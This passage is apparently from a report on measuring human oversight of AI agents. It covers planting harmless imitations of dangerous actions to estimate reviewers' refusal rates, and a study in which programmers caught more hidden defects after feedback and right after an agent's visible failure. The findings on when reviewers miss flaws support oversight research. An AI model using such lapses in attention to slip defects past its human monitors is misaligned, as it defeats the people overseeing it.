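An organization could test whether its staff catch dangerous actions by planting harmless imitations among real prompts, as Anthropic's vendor did. If one real prompt in 100 were dangerous, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 real prompts to find 100 dangerous ones. Planting 100 imitations gives the same number without that search. If staff refused 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true refusal rate would run from roughly 8% to 22%. The organization would also need to count refusals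 of safe actions, because someone who refused everything would otherwise pass the test.

Telling people about their misses may improve their attention. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and any gain in alertness may be brief. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people.
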